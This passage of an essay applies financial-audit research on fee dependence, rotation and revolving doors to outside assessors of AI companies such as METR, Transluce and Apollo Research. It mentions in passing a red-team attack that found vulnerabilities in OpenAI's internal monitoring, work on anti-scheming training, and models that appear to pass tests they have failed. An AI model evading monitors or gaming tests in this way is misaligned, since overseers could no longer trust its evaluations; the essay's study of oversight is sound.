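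If nobody can sue the auditor, covering up is profitable with both clients, and ten times more so with the large one. Whether auditors treat their biggest clients harshly or leniently should therefore depend heavily on liability.

### Large clients of US audit offices

Reynolds and Francis studied the local offices of the five largest US audit firms, because each office signs up its own clients and issues its own reports. Each firm's largest client accounted for less than 0.2% of the firm's business, measured by clients' sales, but the average client accounted for about 8% of its office's business. Losing a big client could mean job cuts at the office and lower pay for its partners.

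The researchers used the letterhead of each audit report to identify the office that conducted the audit, which gave them a sample of 6,747 companies and 499 offices for the 1996 financial year. They estimated each client's share of its office's fees from the logarithm of the client's sales, which is closely correlated with audit fees.

First, they looked at 2,439 companies that had made a loss or were spending more cash than they earned. Auditors gave 224 of these a going-concern warning. After allowing for factors such as bankruptcy risk, debt and earlier warnings, an office's more important clients received more warnings, the opposite of what would be expected if offices were protecting their fees. A client's estimated odds of a warning rise by about 13% when its share of the office's business rises by ten percentage points, though this result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical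 significance.

In a second test, on 4,952 companies, more important clients had smaller discretionary accruals. When a client's share was ten percentage points higher, its discretionary accruals were lower by about 0.4% of its assets, compared with an average of 8.7%. Reynolds and Francis concluded that auditors protect their reputations by being stricter with large clients.

In September 2000, Francis sent the paper to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which was considering a ban on consulting for audit clients, and wrote that there was no evidence that dependence on fees made auditors lenient. Francis held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the five firms in the study. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. It had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million a year, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but it was a very important client for the Houston office.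 Its collapse shows that fear of lawsuits and disgrace can fail to keep an auditor strict with the kind of client where it should work best, though one case does not refute an average across thousands of companies.

Going-concern warnings and accruals are also weak measures of audit quality. Because the study uses the logarithm of sales, a client with $1 billion in sales counts for only one and a half times as much as a client with $10 million. Any client of an office with few clients therefore scores as important, and the study partly compares small offices with large ones. The result for going-concern warnings still held when Reynolds and Francis dropped offices with fewer than three clients. Later studies of large clients have had mixed results.

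### China before and after its legal reforms

If liability makes auditors strict with large clients, they should become stricter when liability increases. Chen, Sun and Wu (2010) provide a test from China in *Client importance, institutional improvements, and audit quality in China*. They measured how important each client was to the individual auditors responsible for it, which is closer to the decision-maker than measuring its importance to a whole office. They then looked at how often those auditors issued a modified opinion, meaning anything other than a clean one.

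From 1995 to 2000, auditors in China were less likely to issue a modified opinion if the client was important to them, but from 2001 to 2004 they were more likely to. Chinese law and regulation were friendlier to investors in the second period. In early 2002, for example, the Supreme People's Court told lower courts to start accepting investors' claims over false statements if the regulator had already punished the company.

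This is better evidence about liability than the US study because the relationship reversed within one country as the rules changed. But Chen, Sun and Wu had no comparison group unaffected by the reforms, and China's audit profession and stock market were also changing quickly in other ways.

Another Chinese study, however, Chen, Li and Chi's *Client importance and audit quality*, found that audits were worse for clients who mattered more to a partner. It measured quality by audit adjustments, the corrections an auditor makes to a client's figures before the client publishes them. The two studies are not directly comparable, but their results may differ because audit opinions are public and adjustments are not. An auditor who fears lawsuits may be strict where investors can see the result and more lenient in private. The same could happen in AI oversight, where assessors settle many disputes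 with the company before they publish anything.

Most AI assessors today are more like Chinese auditors of the 1990s than American ones, because nobody has an established right to sue them for missing a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would make licensed verifiers immune from most such claims. Assessors still have reputations to lose, since a catastrophe at a leading AI company would draw enormous attention to whoever had approved its model. But that risk encourages careful work only if a missed fault eventually causes visible harm and someone traces it back to the assessment. Until assessors face more liability, limits on dependence matter more in AI than in financial auditing.

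### How accountants limit fee dependence

The usual measure is simple:

fee share = yearly fees from the client ÷ the audit firm's total yearly fees

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which writes the profession's global ethics code, sets the limit at 15% of an audit firm's total fees for clients of public interest, such as listed companies, banks and insurers. If a client exceeds 15% for two years in a row, the firm must tell the client's board and consider having an outside accountant review the second year's audit before the firm issues its opinion. The dependence must also be disclosed publicly. After five consecutive years above 15%, the firm must resign unless a regulator or professional body agrees that there is a compelling public interest in its staying.

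The code is looser for other clients. The limit is 30%, and a firm that exceeds it for five years in a row must consider an outside review but does not have to resign.

The European Union also sets a 15% threshold for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers, but it applies only when a client's share of the auditor's fees exceeds 15% three years in a row. The auditor must then discuss the risk with the client's audit committee, which considers whether another auditor should review the work before publication. If the share stays above 15%, the committee decides whether the auditor can continue, for two more years at most.

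The 15% figure seems to be a convention. Neither Reynolds and Francis nor Chen, Sun and Wu looked for a point where dependence becomes dangerous, and an auditor that gets 14% of its income from one client is presumably not much more independent than one that gets 16%.

Measuring a client's share of the whole firm's income also misses Andersen's problem in Houston. Under the international code, firms should address the threat when one client provides a large part of a single office's or partner's income, but the code sets no percentage. An Australian standard that Reynolds and Francis cite suggested 15% as a rule of thumb for an office.

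### Three assessors, measured three ways

The level at which someone measures dependence can change the answer completely. Take three invented assessors of the same AI company.

- A consultancy has revenue of $10 billion, including $30 million from the AI company. The unit doing the assessment has revenue of $60 million. The partner who leads the work manages contracts worth $40 million.
- A nonprofit charges no fee. It spends $40 million a year from donors and uses another $10 million of free computing from the AI company. The team that tests this company's models costs $5 million in cash and uses all of the free computing.
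- A near-shore vendor has revenue of $25 million, of which $20 million comes from the AI company. It employs a separate team for this contract.

| Level | Consultancy | Nonprofit | Near-shore vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole organisation | 0.3% | 0% of fees, but 20% of resources | 80% |
| Unit doing the work | 50% | 0% of fees, but 67% of resources | 100% |
| Person leading the work | 75% of the contracts they manage | No fee, but the research needs the company's models | 100% |

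The rules apply to these three assessors very differently.

| Rule | Consultancy | Nonprofit | Near-shore vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of the firm's fees (international code and EU) | Within the limit | Within the limit | Over the limit |
| 15% of an office's fees (Australian rule of thumb) | Over the limit | Within the limit | Over the limit |
| Large part of one office's or partner's income (international code) | Needs safeguards | Not affected | Needs safeguards |
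| 15% of the organisation's resources, counting free computing | Within the limit | Over the limit | Over the limit |

Losing the AI company would barely affect the consultancy, but the partner leading the work might lose a bonus or a job. Since the partner decides what goes into the report, the 75% matters more than the 0.3%. The consultancy can fix much of this problem without giving up the contract. It can set the partner's pay without reference to this client, promise the unit's staff other work if the contract ends, and have a partner from another unit review the findings.

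Accountants' rules don't apply to the nonprofit, because free computing is not a fee. The 20% is also somewhat misleading, because it values the computing at the price a customer would pay, and providing it may cost the AI company much less. But unlike a consultancy, which can look for another client if it loses one, a nonprofit that loses access to an unreleased model cannot buy it anywhere else.

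The vendor is over every limit, and it would probably fail if the AI company left. The international code would still allow it to continue for five years with outside reviews, which is a very long time in AI. The AI company should treat the vendor's analysts as extra staff and not cite their work as independent evidence.

The 15% limit would also be hard to meet for any specialist that depends on fees from frontier AI companies. It would need at least seven clients, because six equal clients would each provide 16.7% of its income. Few companies build the most capable models, so a specialist could meet the limit only by taking on other kinds of client, raising donations or government money, or working for a pooled fund.

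### Who funds AI evaluators

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) examined 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and how they tested it. For each evaluation, the paper identified who carried it out and who funded that organisation. Developers carried out 68% of the evaluations themselves, and others carried out the remaining 166 or so.

The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. Much of the funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. This concentration is greater than chance would produce, though it does not show that the funders influence results. An assessor with ten donors may be less diversified than it looks if several of those donors get their money from the same place.

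The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it could miss other ties. It also depends on what developers chose to put in their system cards. A developer that ignored an outside evaluation, or never allowed one, would not appear in the data.

Evaluators have taken different approaches to funding. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes a policy of charging market fees that never depend on the results and refusing grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. One advantage of this approach is that an outsider who knew Apollo's accounts could calculate each client's fee share and apply the accountants' limits. METR takes no fees, but this still leaves forms of dependence that are harder to measure.

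Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators today depend on companies' goodwill, and they want an evaluator's access and finances to be secure whatever it finds. Limiting the share of an evaluator's fees that comes from any one client helps only with the finances.

### The case against METR's independence

METR has tried harder than most to avoid money from AI companies. METR says it runs on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by their employees or at their direction. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income.

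In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give evaluators such as METR access like an employee's, and compared this to regulators placing supervisors in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR was not meaningfully independent, that it had too few people, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had.

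METR accepts free tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for the use of their models. Gyges argues that tokens are worth cash because they are the main thing these companies sell, and that METR could resell its tokens for many millions of dollars if it were less scrupulous. On its website, METR acknowledges the tokens and calls them "significant" but does not give their value.

Gyges is right that free tokens are a form of support, but METR has $71 million in recent commitments and could presumably buy much of what it needs at the normal price. It lacks that option only for models that the public cannot use. METR could settle most of the argument by paying for the tokens it uses on released models and publishing the value of the free tokens it uses on unreleased ones.

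Gyges also links METR's funding to investors in Anthropic. The largest funder of nonprofit work on AI risk is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which Coefficient Giving had funded.

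Gyges suspects everyone involved understood that the RAND money would probably reach METR, but acknowledges having no proof. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it makes up about 14%, so METR could survive without it. It is also unclear which way such donors would push. They would lose money if a harsh report hurt Anthropic, but they fund this work because they worry about dangerous AI and may well want harsh reports.

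This is therefore weak evidence of bias, but it does reveal a gap in METR's safeguards. METR's website describes a ban on donations from employees of frontier AI companies but does not mention investors, who can have just as much at stake. Bak-Coleman makes a similar complaint about AEF-1, which allows donors' stakes in AI companies to go undisclosed.

Gyges considers METR's social ties the most serious problem, and the evidence for them is strong because much of it comes from METR itself. In a passage Gyges quotes, METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff.

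*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. The article adds that an Anthropic employee has moved to METR. Bak-Coleman writes that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited in the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but that the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his recent job at OpenAI.

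Ties like these would get financial auditors into trouble. In 2016, Ernst & Young agreed to pay $9.3 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that two of its partners had become too close to clients. One had been in a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer. Gyges's claim that METR would fail an accountant's independence test is a plausible guess, but nobody has applied such a test to METR's staff individually.

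AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. Their suitability is a good reason to employ them, but it only weakly supports letting them judge their friends' work. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review them publicly. METR should do this, since the review would cost little compared with its budget and would replace an argument about friendships with a list of who must stay out of which assessment.

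Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, only a small share of whom evaluate models, and Anthropic's in the thousands. METR could not watch everything that happens at Anthropic, but a small team can still find particular faults. METR's *Updates* describe an exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system for three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities.

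The objection about authority is harder to answer. Bank supervisors have legal powers, while METR can work at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it, so the comparison with banks overstates the similarity. Even an evaluator with fully independent funding and no friends in the industry would still need the company's permission.

METR's record is evidence that these ties do not stop it from criticizing the companies involved. In May 2026, METR said publicly that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later, so the criticism did not end the relationship in that case. A much stronger test would be how Anthropic reacted if METR told it to withdraw a profitable model.

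### Setting a limit for AI assessors

An AI company's board, or a government that licenses assessors, could adapt the accountants' rules fairly easily. The most important change is to measure dependence for the unit doing the work as well as for the whole organisation. The calculation should count free computing at its normal price. It should also count donations towards the share if their original source owns a large stake in the AI company, even when they arrive through another foundation.

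Anthropic's own standard against financial dependence sets no numerical limit. A reasonable start would be to limit any one client or funder to 15% of the whole organisation's income. Many good units would exceed that share, because specialists in frontier models have few possible clients. The rule could still allow their work if an outside assessor reviews the main findings before publication and the unit's leaders receive no bonus tied to the client. Both safeguards should apply from the first year, because several generations of models would be released during a wait of two to five years.

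A cash reserve would also help. An assessor that gets 20% of its yearly budget from one AI company can replace a year of that support with savings of the same amount. Donors who want tougher assessments could fund the reserve on the condition that the assessor uses it only if a company withdraws its support. The assessor would still lose the client, but it would not have to lay off staff because a company objected to their report.

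## Setting how long an assessor may stay

An assessor that stays with an AI company for years learns how the company works in practice, including which monitors often break down and which engineer keeps the complete logs. But the assessor's staff may also become friends with the people they examine, and the assessor will want to keep work that it can now do cheaply. Rotation, a rule that makes the assessor leave after a set time, gives up some of that knowledge to limit the other two effects.

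### Changing the firm or the person

In financial auditing, rotation can mean replacing the audit firm or only the partner who leads the audit. A new partner has no friendships with the client's managers and may question things that the old partner had stopped noticing. The firm keeps its files and most of the team, so it loses little knowledge. But the firm still wants to keep the client, and the new partner may hesitate to overrule a colleague's earlier decisions. Replacing the firm avoids these problems, but the new firm has to learn the client's business from the beginning.

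In the United States, the lead partner on a company's audit and the partner who reviews it must leave after five years and stay away for another five. Their firm can stay indefinitely. Deloitte, for example, has audited Procter & Gamble since 1890. In 2011, the board that inspects US auditors asked for comments on making firms rotate too, but it met strong opposition and later dropped the idea.

The European Union limits how long both an audit partner and an audit firm may serve a listed company, bank or insurer. The partner must leave after seven years at most and stay away for three. The firm must leave after ten years and stay away for four, though member states can let it stay for 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms audit the company jointly.

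Requiring both gives the client a fresh look more often, and departing auditors may be more critical, but auditors have less reason to invest in understanding a client they will soon leave (Pettinicchio, 2020, *Empirical evidence*).

### Why long relationships look good

Myers, Myers and Omer (2003), in *Exploring the Term of the Auditor-Client Relationship and the Quality of Earnings*, studied more than 42,000 company-years of US data from 1988 to 2000. The longer an audit firm had served a client, the less extreme the client's accruals were, whether they raised profit or lowered it. One would expect the opposite if long service made auditors lenient. Carcello and Nagy (2004) used a more direct measure, fraud, in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*. They found fraud was more likely in the first three years of an audit relationship, and no more likely when the relationship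 was long.

However, these companies were free to keep or replace their audit firm, and those that replace it frequently differ from those that don't. Some have argued with their auditor over the accounts, and some auditors resign because a client looks risky.

Suppose that an auditor's length of service has no effect on audit quality. Out of 100 companies, 20 have messy accounts and change auditors every two years, while 80 have clean accounts and change auditors every 20 years. In a typical year, ten of the messy companies and four of the clean ones have a new auditor. Messy companies then make up 71% of first-year audits but only 20% of all audits, so new auditors will seem to do worse work. Researchers adjust for differences they can measure, such as size and growth, but they can't measure a finance director's honesty.

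Findings from voluntary changes also don't show how a deadline affects the auditor. An auditor who can always be reappointed has the same incentives in the ninth year as in the third, according to Bocconi University's summary of Italian research. Under a compulsory rule, the auditor eventually reaches a final term, when pleasing the client can no longer win it reappointment.

### Compulsory changes in Italy

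In 1975, long before the rest of the EU, Italy began requiring listed companies to change audit firms. For decades, auditors served three-year terms that companies could renew twice, for a maximum of nine years.

*Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) uses data on fees and hours worked. New auditors worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year but charged 16% less. They later charged more than normal, and the extra fees exceeded the first-year discount. Departing auditors charged 7% more than normal in their last year, with no sign that they worked less.

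This looks like the low-balling DeAngelo described, and the extra hours address Simunic and Stein's objection that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. In the earlier example, costs were $5 million in the first year and $3 million in each later year. At those rates, keeping one assessor for 11 years costs an average of $3.2 million a year, while changing assessors every three years costs an average of $3.7 million, about 15% more.

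Cameran and colleagues also found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a compulsory change of firm than in later years, and concluded that the Italian evidence does not support compulsory rotation. This is good evidence that changing firms is disruptive. But the comparison is between early and late years under the same rule, so it cannot show whether the rule raised quality throughout the nine years. An auditor who knows that a competitor will take over the files may be more careful from the start.

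Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2014), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, looked at the same system one term at a time. Auditors could be reappointed after the first and second terms but not the third, so the researchers expected the third to have the best audits, and it did, judging by how cautious the clients' accounts were. The result fits the theory that auditors become stricter once they have no renewal to win, but also the simpler explanation that they knew the client better by then. The study cannot fully separate the two. Italy has since replaced the renewable terms with a non-renewable nine-year appointment.

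Reviews of the wider research offer only weak support for making firms rotate. ICAS, the professional body for Scotland's chartered accountants, called the evidence on quality and independence inconclusive, though it found some sign that rotation makes auditors *look* more independent. *The audit mandatory rotation rule* (Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio, 2015) reported that studies had not proved that the benefits outweigh the costs. Accountants have an interest in these conclusions because rotation makes large firms give up long-standing clients, and an institute run by the audit firm EY published the second review. I still think both summaries are fair, because the individual studies disagree.

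### Changing the partner in China

Chinese rules make the partners who sign a listed company's audit report step aside after five years. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses normally confidential records of audit adjustments. These corrections are a better measure of audit quality than accruals because they record something the auditor did.

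ACCA, another accountants' professional body, summarises the results (ACCA, 2018). Auditors made adjustments in 77% of audits in a partner's final year, 75% in a new partner's first year and 66% in years unaffected by a compulsory change of partner. Almost twice as many adjustments lowered profit as raised it, and the reductions averaged 16.2%, which an investor would want to know about.

The increase in the final year is more informative. A departing partner knows only a little more about the client than a year earlier, so better knowledge is unlikely to explain a sudden rise. The partner probably became stricter because a successor was about to read the files. The increase in the first year suggests the new partner also found things the old one had missed or tolerated.

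The effect of rotation depends on the successor being willing to criticise. CUHK Business School warns that close connections between incoming and outgoing audit partners in China may weaken it. Partners there can also return to a former client after at least two years away, and those who do tend to issue more favourable opinions than partners in other audits.

### South Korea's designated auditors

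South Korea combines rotation with appointment by the government. Legislators overhauled its audit law after Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering was caught hiding huge losses. Under the reform, which took effect in late 2018, listed companies choose their own auditor for six years, then the financial regulator designates one for the next three. The first auditors designated under this rule examined companies' 2020 accounts.

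A company cannot hire its designated auditor for the first year after the designation ends, so the auditor has little to gain from pleasing it. An auditor the company chose knows that another auditor will soon review its work. New auditors disagreed with their predecessors about past accounts often enough that in 2020 the regulator arranged for a panel to mediate. These disputes are expensive, but some of them presumably concerned real errors.

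South Korea had tried both parts of this system separately. *Does Auditor Designation by the Regulatory Authority Improve Audit Quality?* (Kim and Yi, 2009) examines an older rule under which the regulator designated auditors for companies it thought likely to manipulate their accounts. These companies had smaller discretionary accruals than companies that chose their own auditor. Because the regulator had picked suspicious companies, selection alone would probably have produced larger accruals. However, the companies may also have behaved better because they knew the regulator was watching.

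From 2006 to 2010, South Korea also made companies change audit firms after six years but let them choose the replacement. *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality and Audit Fees* (Kwon, Lim and Simnett, 2014) found higher fees and no significant change in quality.

The two studies suggest that rotation achieves more when somebody other than the audited company chooses the new auditor. This conclusion is tentative because the studies covered different companies and relied on accruals, but evidence from Gujarat is consistent with it. A three-year limit did not keep auditors honest there, while reforms that included random assignment largely did.

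The effects of South Korea's current rule are harder to measure, because the country introduced minimum audit hours at about the same time and the pandemic disrupted the first designated audits. Companies have complained about the cost. In late 2024, the regulator announced that companies with well-governed audits could postpone designation by three years, which would give them nine years of free choice. The exemption rewards good governance, but it also lets companies spend longer with auditors they chose, and the regulator has to be able to tell whether a company's audits are well governed or only look that way in its documents.

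### People who change sides

Limiting how long an assessor may serve does not prevent its staff from going to work for the company it assesses. In 2001, the US Securities and Exchange Commission brought a case against Arthur Andersen over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company. The commission noted that until 1997, every chief financial officer and chief accounting officer in Waste Management's history as a public company was a former Andersen auditor.

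Auditors who take jobs at the companies they audit can weaken audits both before and after they move. An auditor who hopes for such a job may avoid annoying a future boss. After the move, the former auditor knows what the audit team checks and what it skips, and old colleagues may be too trusting.

The evidence on auditors who move to their clients is mixed. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found larger abnormal accruals at companies whose officers or directors included a former partner of their audit firm. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no such problem when companies hired financial executives from their auditor. The results could differ because a former partner on the board may have more influence over old colleagues than a mid-level auditor who becomes a finance manager.

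Research on credit ratings gives more direct evidence of how the hope of a job affects an assessor's work. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before moving to them. However, Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, found that more accurate analysts were more likely to get jobs at investment banks. The hope of a job gives analysts a reason to do good work if the employer wants skill, but a reason to inflate ratings if it wants a favour. AI companies want skilled evaluators, but an evaluator judging a company that may hire them may still have a reason to favour it.

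Cooling-off periods make it harder for a company to reward a lenient assessor with a job. In the United States, an audit firm cannot audit a company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on its audit within roughly the past year, so the firm loses the client if someone moves too soon. The EU instead restricts the individual, requiring the partner who led the audit of a listed company, bank or insurer to wait two years before joining its senior management or board.

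AI companies and their assessors hire from the same small group of people. One OpenAI researcher moved to METR, as described earlier, and in 2026 a METR researcher left for OpenAI. OpenAI's November 2026 protocols for embedded assessors include cooling-off periods. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) that it will send individuals to OpenAI. OpenAI approves these individuals and can screen them for conflicts of interest. It could use this power to keep out someone about to join a competitor, but also to keep out a known critic. An outside body, or the board committee that screens other ties, should therefore be able to review any refusal.

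A general ban on joining AI companies would do more harm than good. METR has examined models at four of these companies, so a ban covering every company it assesses would close off much of the field to its staff, and good researchers might not apply. The waiting period should cover only companies the person assessed. A year after the last report they worked on seems reasonable, which would match the wait proposed earlier for people moving from an AI company to an assessor. If the assessor needs to offer pay during that year to recruit people, the money should come from a pooled fund or donors, not from the company that wants to hire them.

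### How long AI assessors stay now

OpenAI's embedded assessors are not at risk of staying too long. Transluce will have six weeks from early December 2026, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay by a team of six. A new financial auditor in Italy would still be learning the client's business after four months.

Short visits also work poorly for AI because the systems change quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want deep periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, further reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring. An assessor who leaves after six weeks cannot do most of this work.

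The hope of renewal is already a problem in Transluce's pilot assessment of OpenAI. The two organizations intend to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be finishing its report while OpenAI decides how much access to give it next time. Transluce stands to lose that access, though not income, since it takes no payment for the pilot.

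Familiarity can also build up before an embedded assessment begins. Apollo Research had already worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent scheming. Any limit on service should count such joint projects, because the people involved got to know each other.

### Rotation with only four assessors

If a company has four qualified assessors to choose from and gives each a three-year term in turn, the first serves in years one to three and returns in year 13, after nine years away. By then, most of the people it knew at the company will probably have left.

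Suppose conflicts of interest rule out two of them, one because it sells the company's products and the other because it helped build the safeguards. The first assessor then returns after only three years. It has good reason to stay friendly with the company and to judge the work of its one remaining competitor leniently, because that competitor will soon review the first assessor's work.

Even this overstates how much choice there is, because assessors specialise. Replacing Apollo Research with Goodfire would also change what gets examined. If only one team can do a particular job, compulsory rotation would leave that job without a competent assessor for three years.

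Changing the people is easier. An assessor can replace the person who leads the work every two or three years and have the successor review the old files, which should produce some of the strictness that Lennox and colleagues found. Personal familiarity also matters in factory inspections, where inspectors report fewer violations on repeat visits. But a new leader may have the same friends as the old one, so the successor should be someone without social ties to the company. Such a person may be hard to find in a team as small and well connected as METR's.

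### Overlapping and fixed terms

Assessors' terms can also overlap. If each assessor serves three years and the next joins for the third, a new one starts every two years. The newcomer learns from the one leaving, and both examine the same evidence for a year, so either can expose something the other has let pass. OpenAI's four current assessors mostly study different questions, so they do little of this checking.

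Overlap requires 50% more assessor time, because the company needs three years of assessor work every two years. The company also runs through the available assessors faster. With four assessors, the first returns after five years away instead of nine. With two, the first returns after one year, so the company in effect has two permanent assessors. Two may still be better than one permanent assessor, provided they reach their conclusions separately before comparing them.

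A fixed term that the company cannot cut short more directly addresses the assessor's fear of losing the work. In the earlier example, an assessor on a three-year contract loses $2 million in the first year and recovers it through $1 million of profit in each of the next two. If the company can dismiss the assessor, staying silent about a fault is worth $2 million at the end of the first year, $1 million at the end of the second and nothing at the end of the third. If the company has to keep the assessor and pay it for all three years, the assessor earns the same income whether or not it reports a fault.

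This works only if the company cannot renew the contract. After three years, the assessor could do another three for $9 million, while a newcomer would need $11 million. The current assessor could therefore charge up to $2 million more than its costs and still win the work, so it could again gain up to $2 million by staying silent in the final year. For a nonprofit that takes no fee, the contract would likewise have to guarantee access for the full term.

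The company could get stuck with a careless assessor, so it needs a way to end the contract for serious failings, and an outside body should judge whether they occurred. A three-year term limits the damage while giving an assessor time to follow several generations of models and check whether managers fixed the faults it reported. No study has established the best term length for this kind of work.

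| Arrangement | Time away with four eligible assessors | Time away with two | What silence protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One permanent assessor, with a new leader every three years | None | None | $2 million, plus access | The organisation still wants to keep the client |
| Three-year terms, one assessor at a time, with dismissal allowed | Nine years | Three years | $2 million, falling to nothing by the end | Each newcomer has to learn the company again |
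| Three-year terms with a one-year overlap, with dismissal allowed | Five years | One year | The same, but the other assessor may expose it | It needs 50% more assessor time |
| Three-year terms that the company cannot cut short or renew | Nine years | Three years | Nothing from the current contract | A poor assessor is hard to remove |

A company with four eligible assessors should combine the last two arrangements, giving each a guaranteed three-year term that overlaps with the next by a year. With only two, it would do better to keep both on guaranteed terms, let an outside body decide on renewals and have each regularly repeat some of the other's work. If only one team has the necessary skills, the company should keep it, change the person in charge and pay for a second team to train alongside it.

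## Staffing the work with contracted and near-shore teams

A guaranteed term protects the organisation that signs the contract, but the people who do the work may still have no job security. Near-shore staff are especially likely to lack it, because their vendor or subsidiary usually employs them only while the client keeps ordering hours.

Suppose an AI company in San Francisco hires a vendor's team in Poland to check its safeguards. The development team that built the safeguards decides how many hours to buy each month, writes the instructions and reads the results. This arrangement is cheap and easy to expand, and the analysts may be very good, but it can undermine the expertise, independence and standing that effective challenge requires.

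No published study compares near-shore AI safety reviewers with staff at headquarters. The closest parallels are in finance. Large audit firms send routine checks to service centres in countries such as India, and banks have moved compliance and risk staff to cities such as Kraków and Bengaluru, but they publish little about how well these centres work. The useful evidence comes from factory inspections and from studies of the distance between auditors and their clients.

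### Instructions, training and experience

Poor instructions can waste a reviewer's expertise. GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, employs people to rate answers from Google's Gemini models. Its raters used to skip prompts that needed knowledge they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. In late 2024, Android Authority reported that new rules required them to assess answers outside their field. A safety reviewer under such a rule might have to grade an answer about viruses without knowing whether it was dangerous. Unless the form let the reviewer record that doubt, the grade would look just like an expert's.

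Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied what makes inspectors report more problems. They analysed 16,795 inspections of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large company between 2004 and 2009. The inspectors checked whether suppliers to international brands followed rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per visit.

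Inspection teams reported more violations when their best-trained member had taken more job-training courses, which taught skills such as spotting a manipulated payroll. Each extra course was associated with 0.14 more violations, or about one more for every seven courses. Graduate degrees made no significant difference, but only 13% of teams included anyone who had one, so the study could have missed an effect.

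*Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) reports that Google's "super raters", whom GlobalLogic hired from 2023, had advanced degrees in particular fields. A biology degree surely helps someone judge an answer about biology, but it doesn't teach them how users get around a filter or how a model can appear to pass a test it has failed. A near-shore team needs training in those things too.

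Teams also reported more violations if their longest-serving member had spent more years at the inspection company, though each additional year made less difference. Managers told Short and colleagues that experienced inspectors learn tricks such as how to detect child labour when no children are present. A vendor that replaces its analysts every year will keep losing this knowledge.

The teams' gender mix also mattered. All-male teams reported the fewest violations, and mixed teams reported 7% more. This may be because most of the factory workers were women, who, according to inspectors, spoke more openly to women. A near-shore team may have a similar advantage in languages that few people at headquarters speak, since it can recognise a dangerous request in Polish slang that an English-speaking reviewer would miss. But it may miss hints in English that a native speaker would catch, so the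 company should test analysts in the languages they will review.

The study compared inspections of the same factory, so a factory's permanent features cannot explain the differences. The company also assigned inspectors mainly by language and availability, so it probably did not send its strictest people to the worst factories. But nobody independently repeated the inspections, and a longer list of violations may include trivial or mistaken ones. A team can also use many minor findings to look diligent.

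### What distance costs a reviewer

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *Geographic Proximity between Auditor and Client*, used data on 12,439 company-years from 2002 to 2005 to test whether US auditors do better work when they are near the client. They counted an auditor as local if its office was in the same metropolitan area as the client's headquarters. In a second version, they also counted offices within 100 kilometres of the headquarters.

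Clients of local auditors had discretionary accruals about 4% lower on average. The gap was about 12% for companies with a single line of business in a single region, and there was no significant gap for companies with several. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the information local auditors get by visiting often, chatting with employees and hearing what customers and competitors say. This advantage fades when much of the business is far from headquarters.

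Jensen, Kim and Yi (2015), in *The geography of US auditors*, also found better-quality accruals when auditors were closer, after allowing for audit fees and for how companies choose auditors. However, both studies rely on accruals, and companies that hire a distant auditor may differ in ways the data do not capture. Choi and colleagues could find no special connection between about 30 Californian companies and the states where their auditors were based, at least 300 miles away.

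An AI company that does most of its research in one building resembles the clients for whom distance mattered most. An analyst in Kraków will not overhear two engineers complaining that a test keeps failing. But much of an AI company's work leaves a digital record, and an analyst abroad who can read the team's messages, test logs and incident reports may learn more than someone in the building who can't. Narrow access is therefore probably a bigger handicap than distance and easier to fix.

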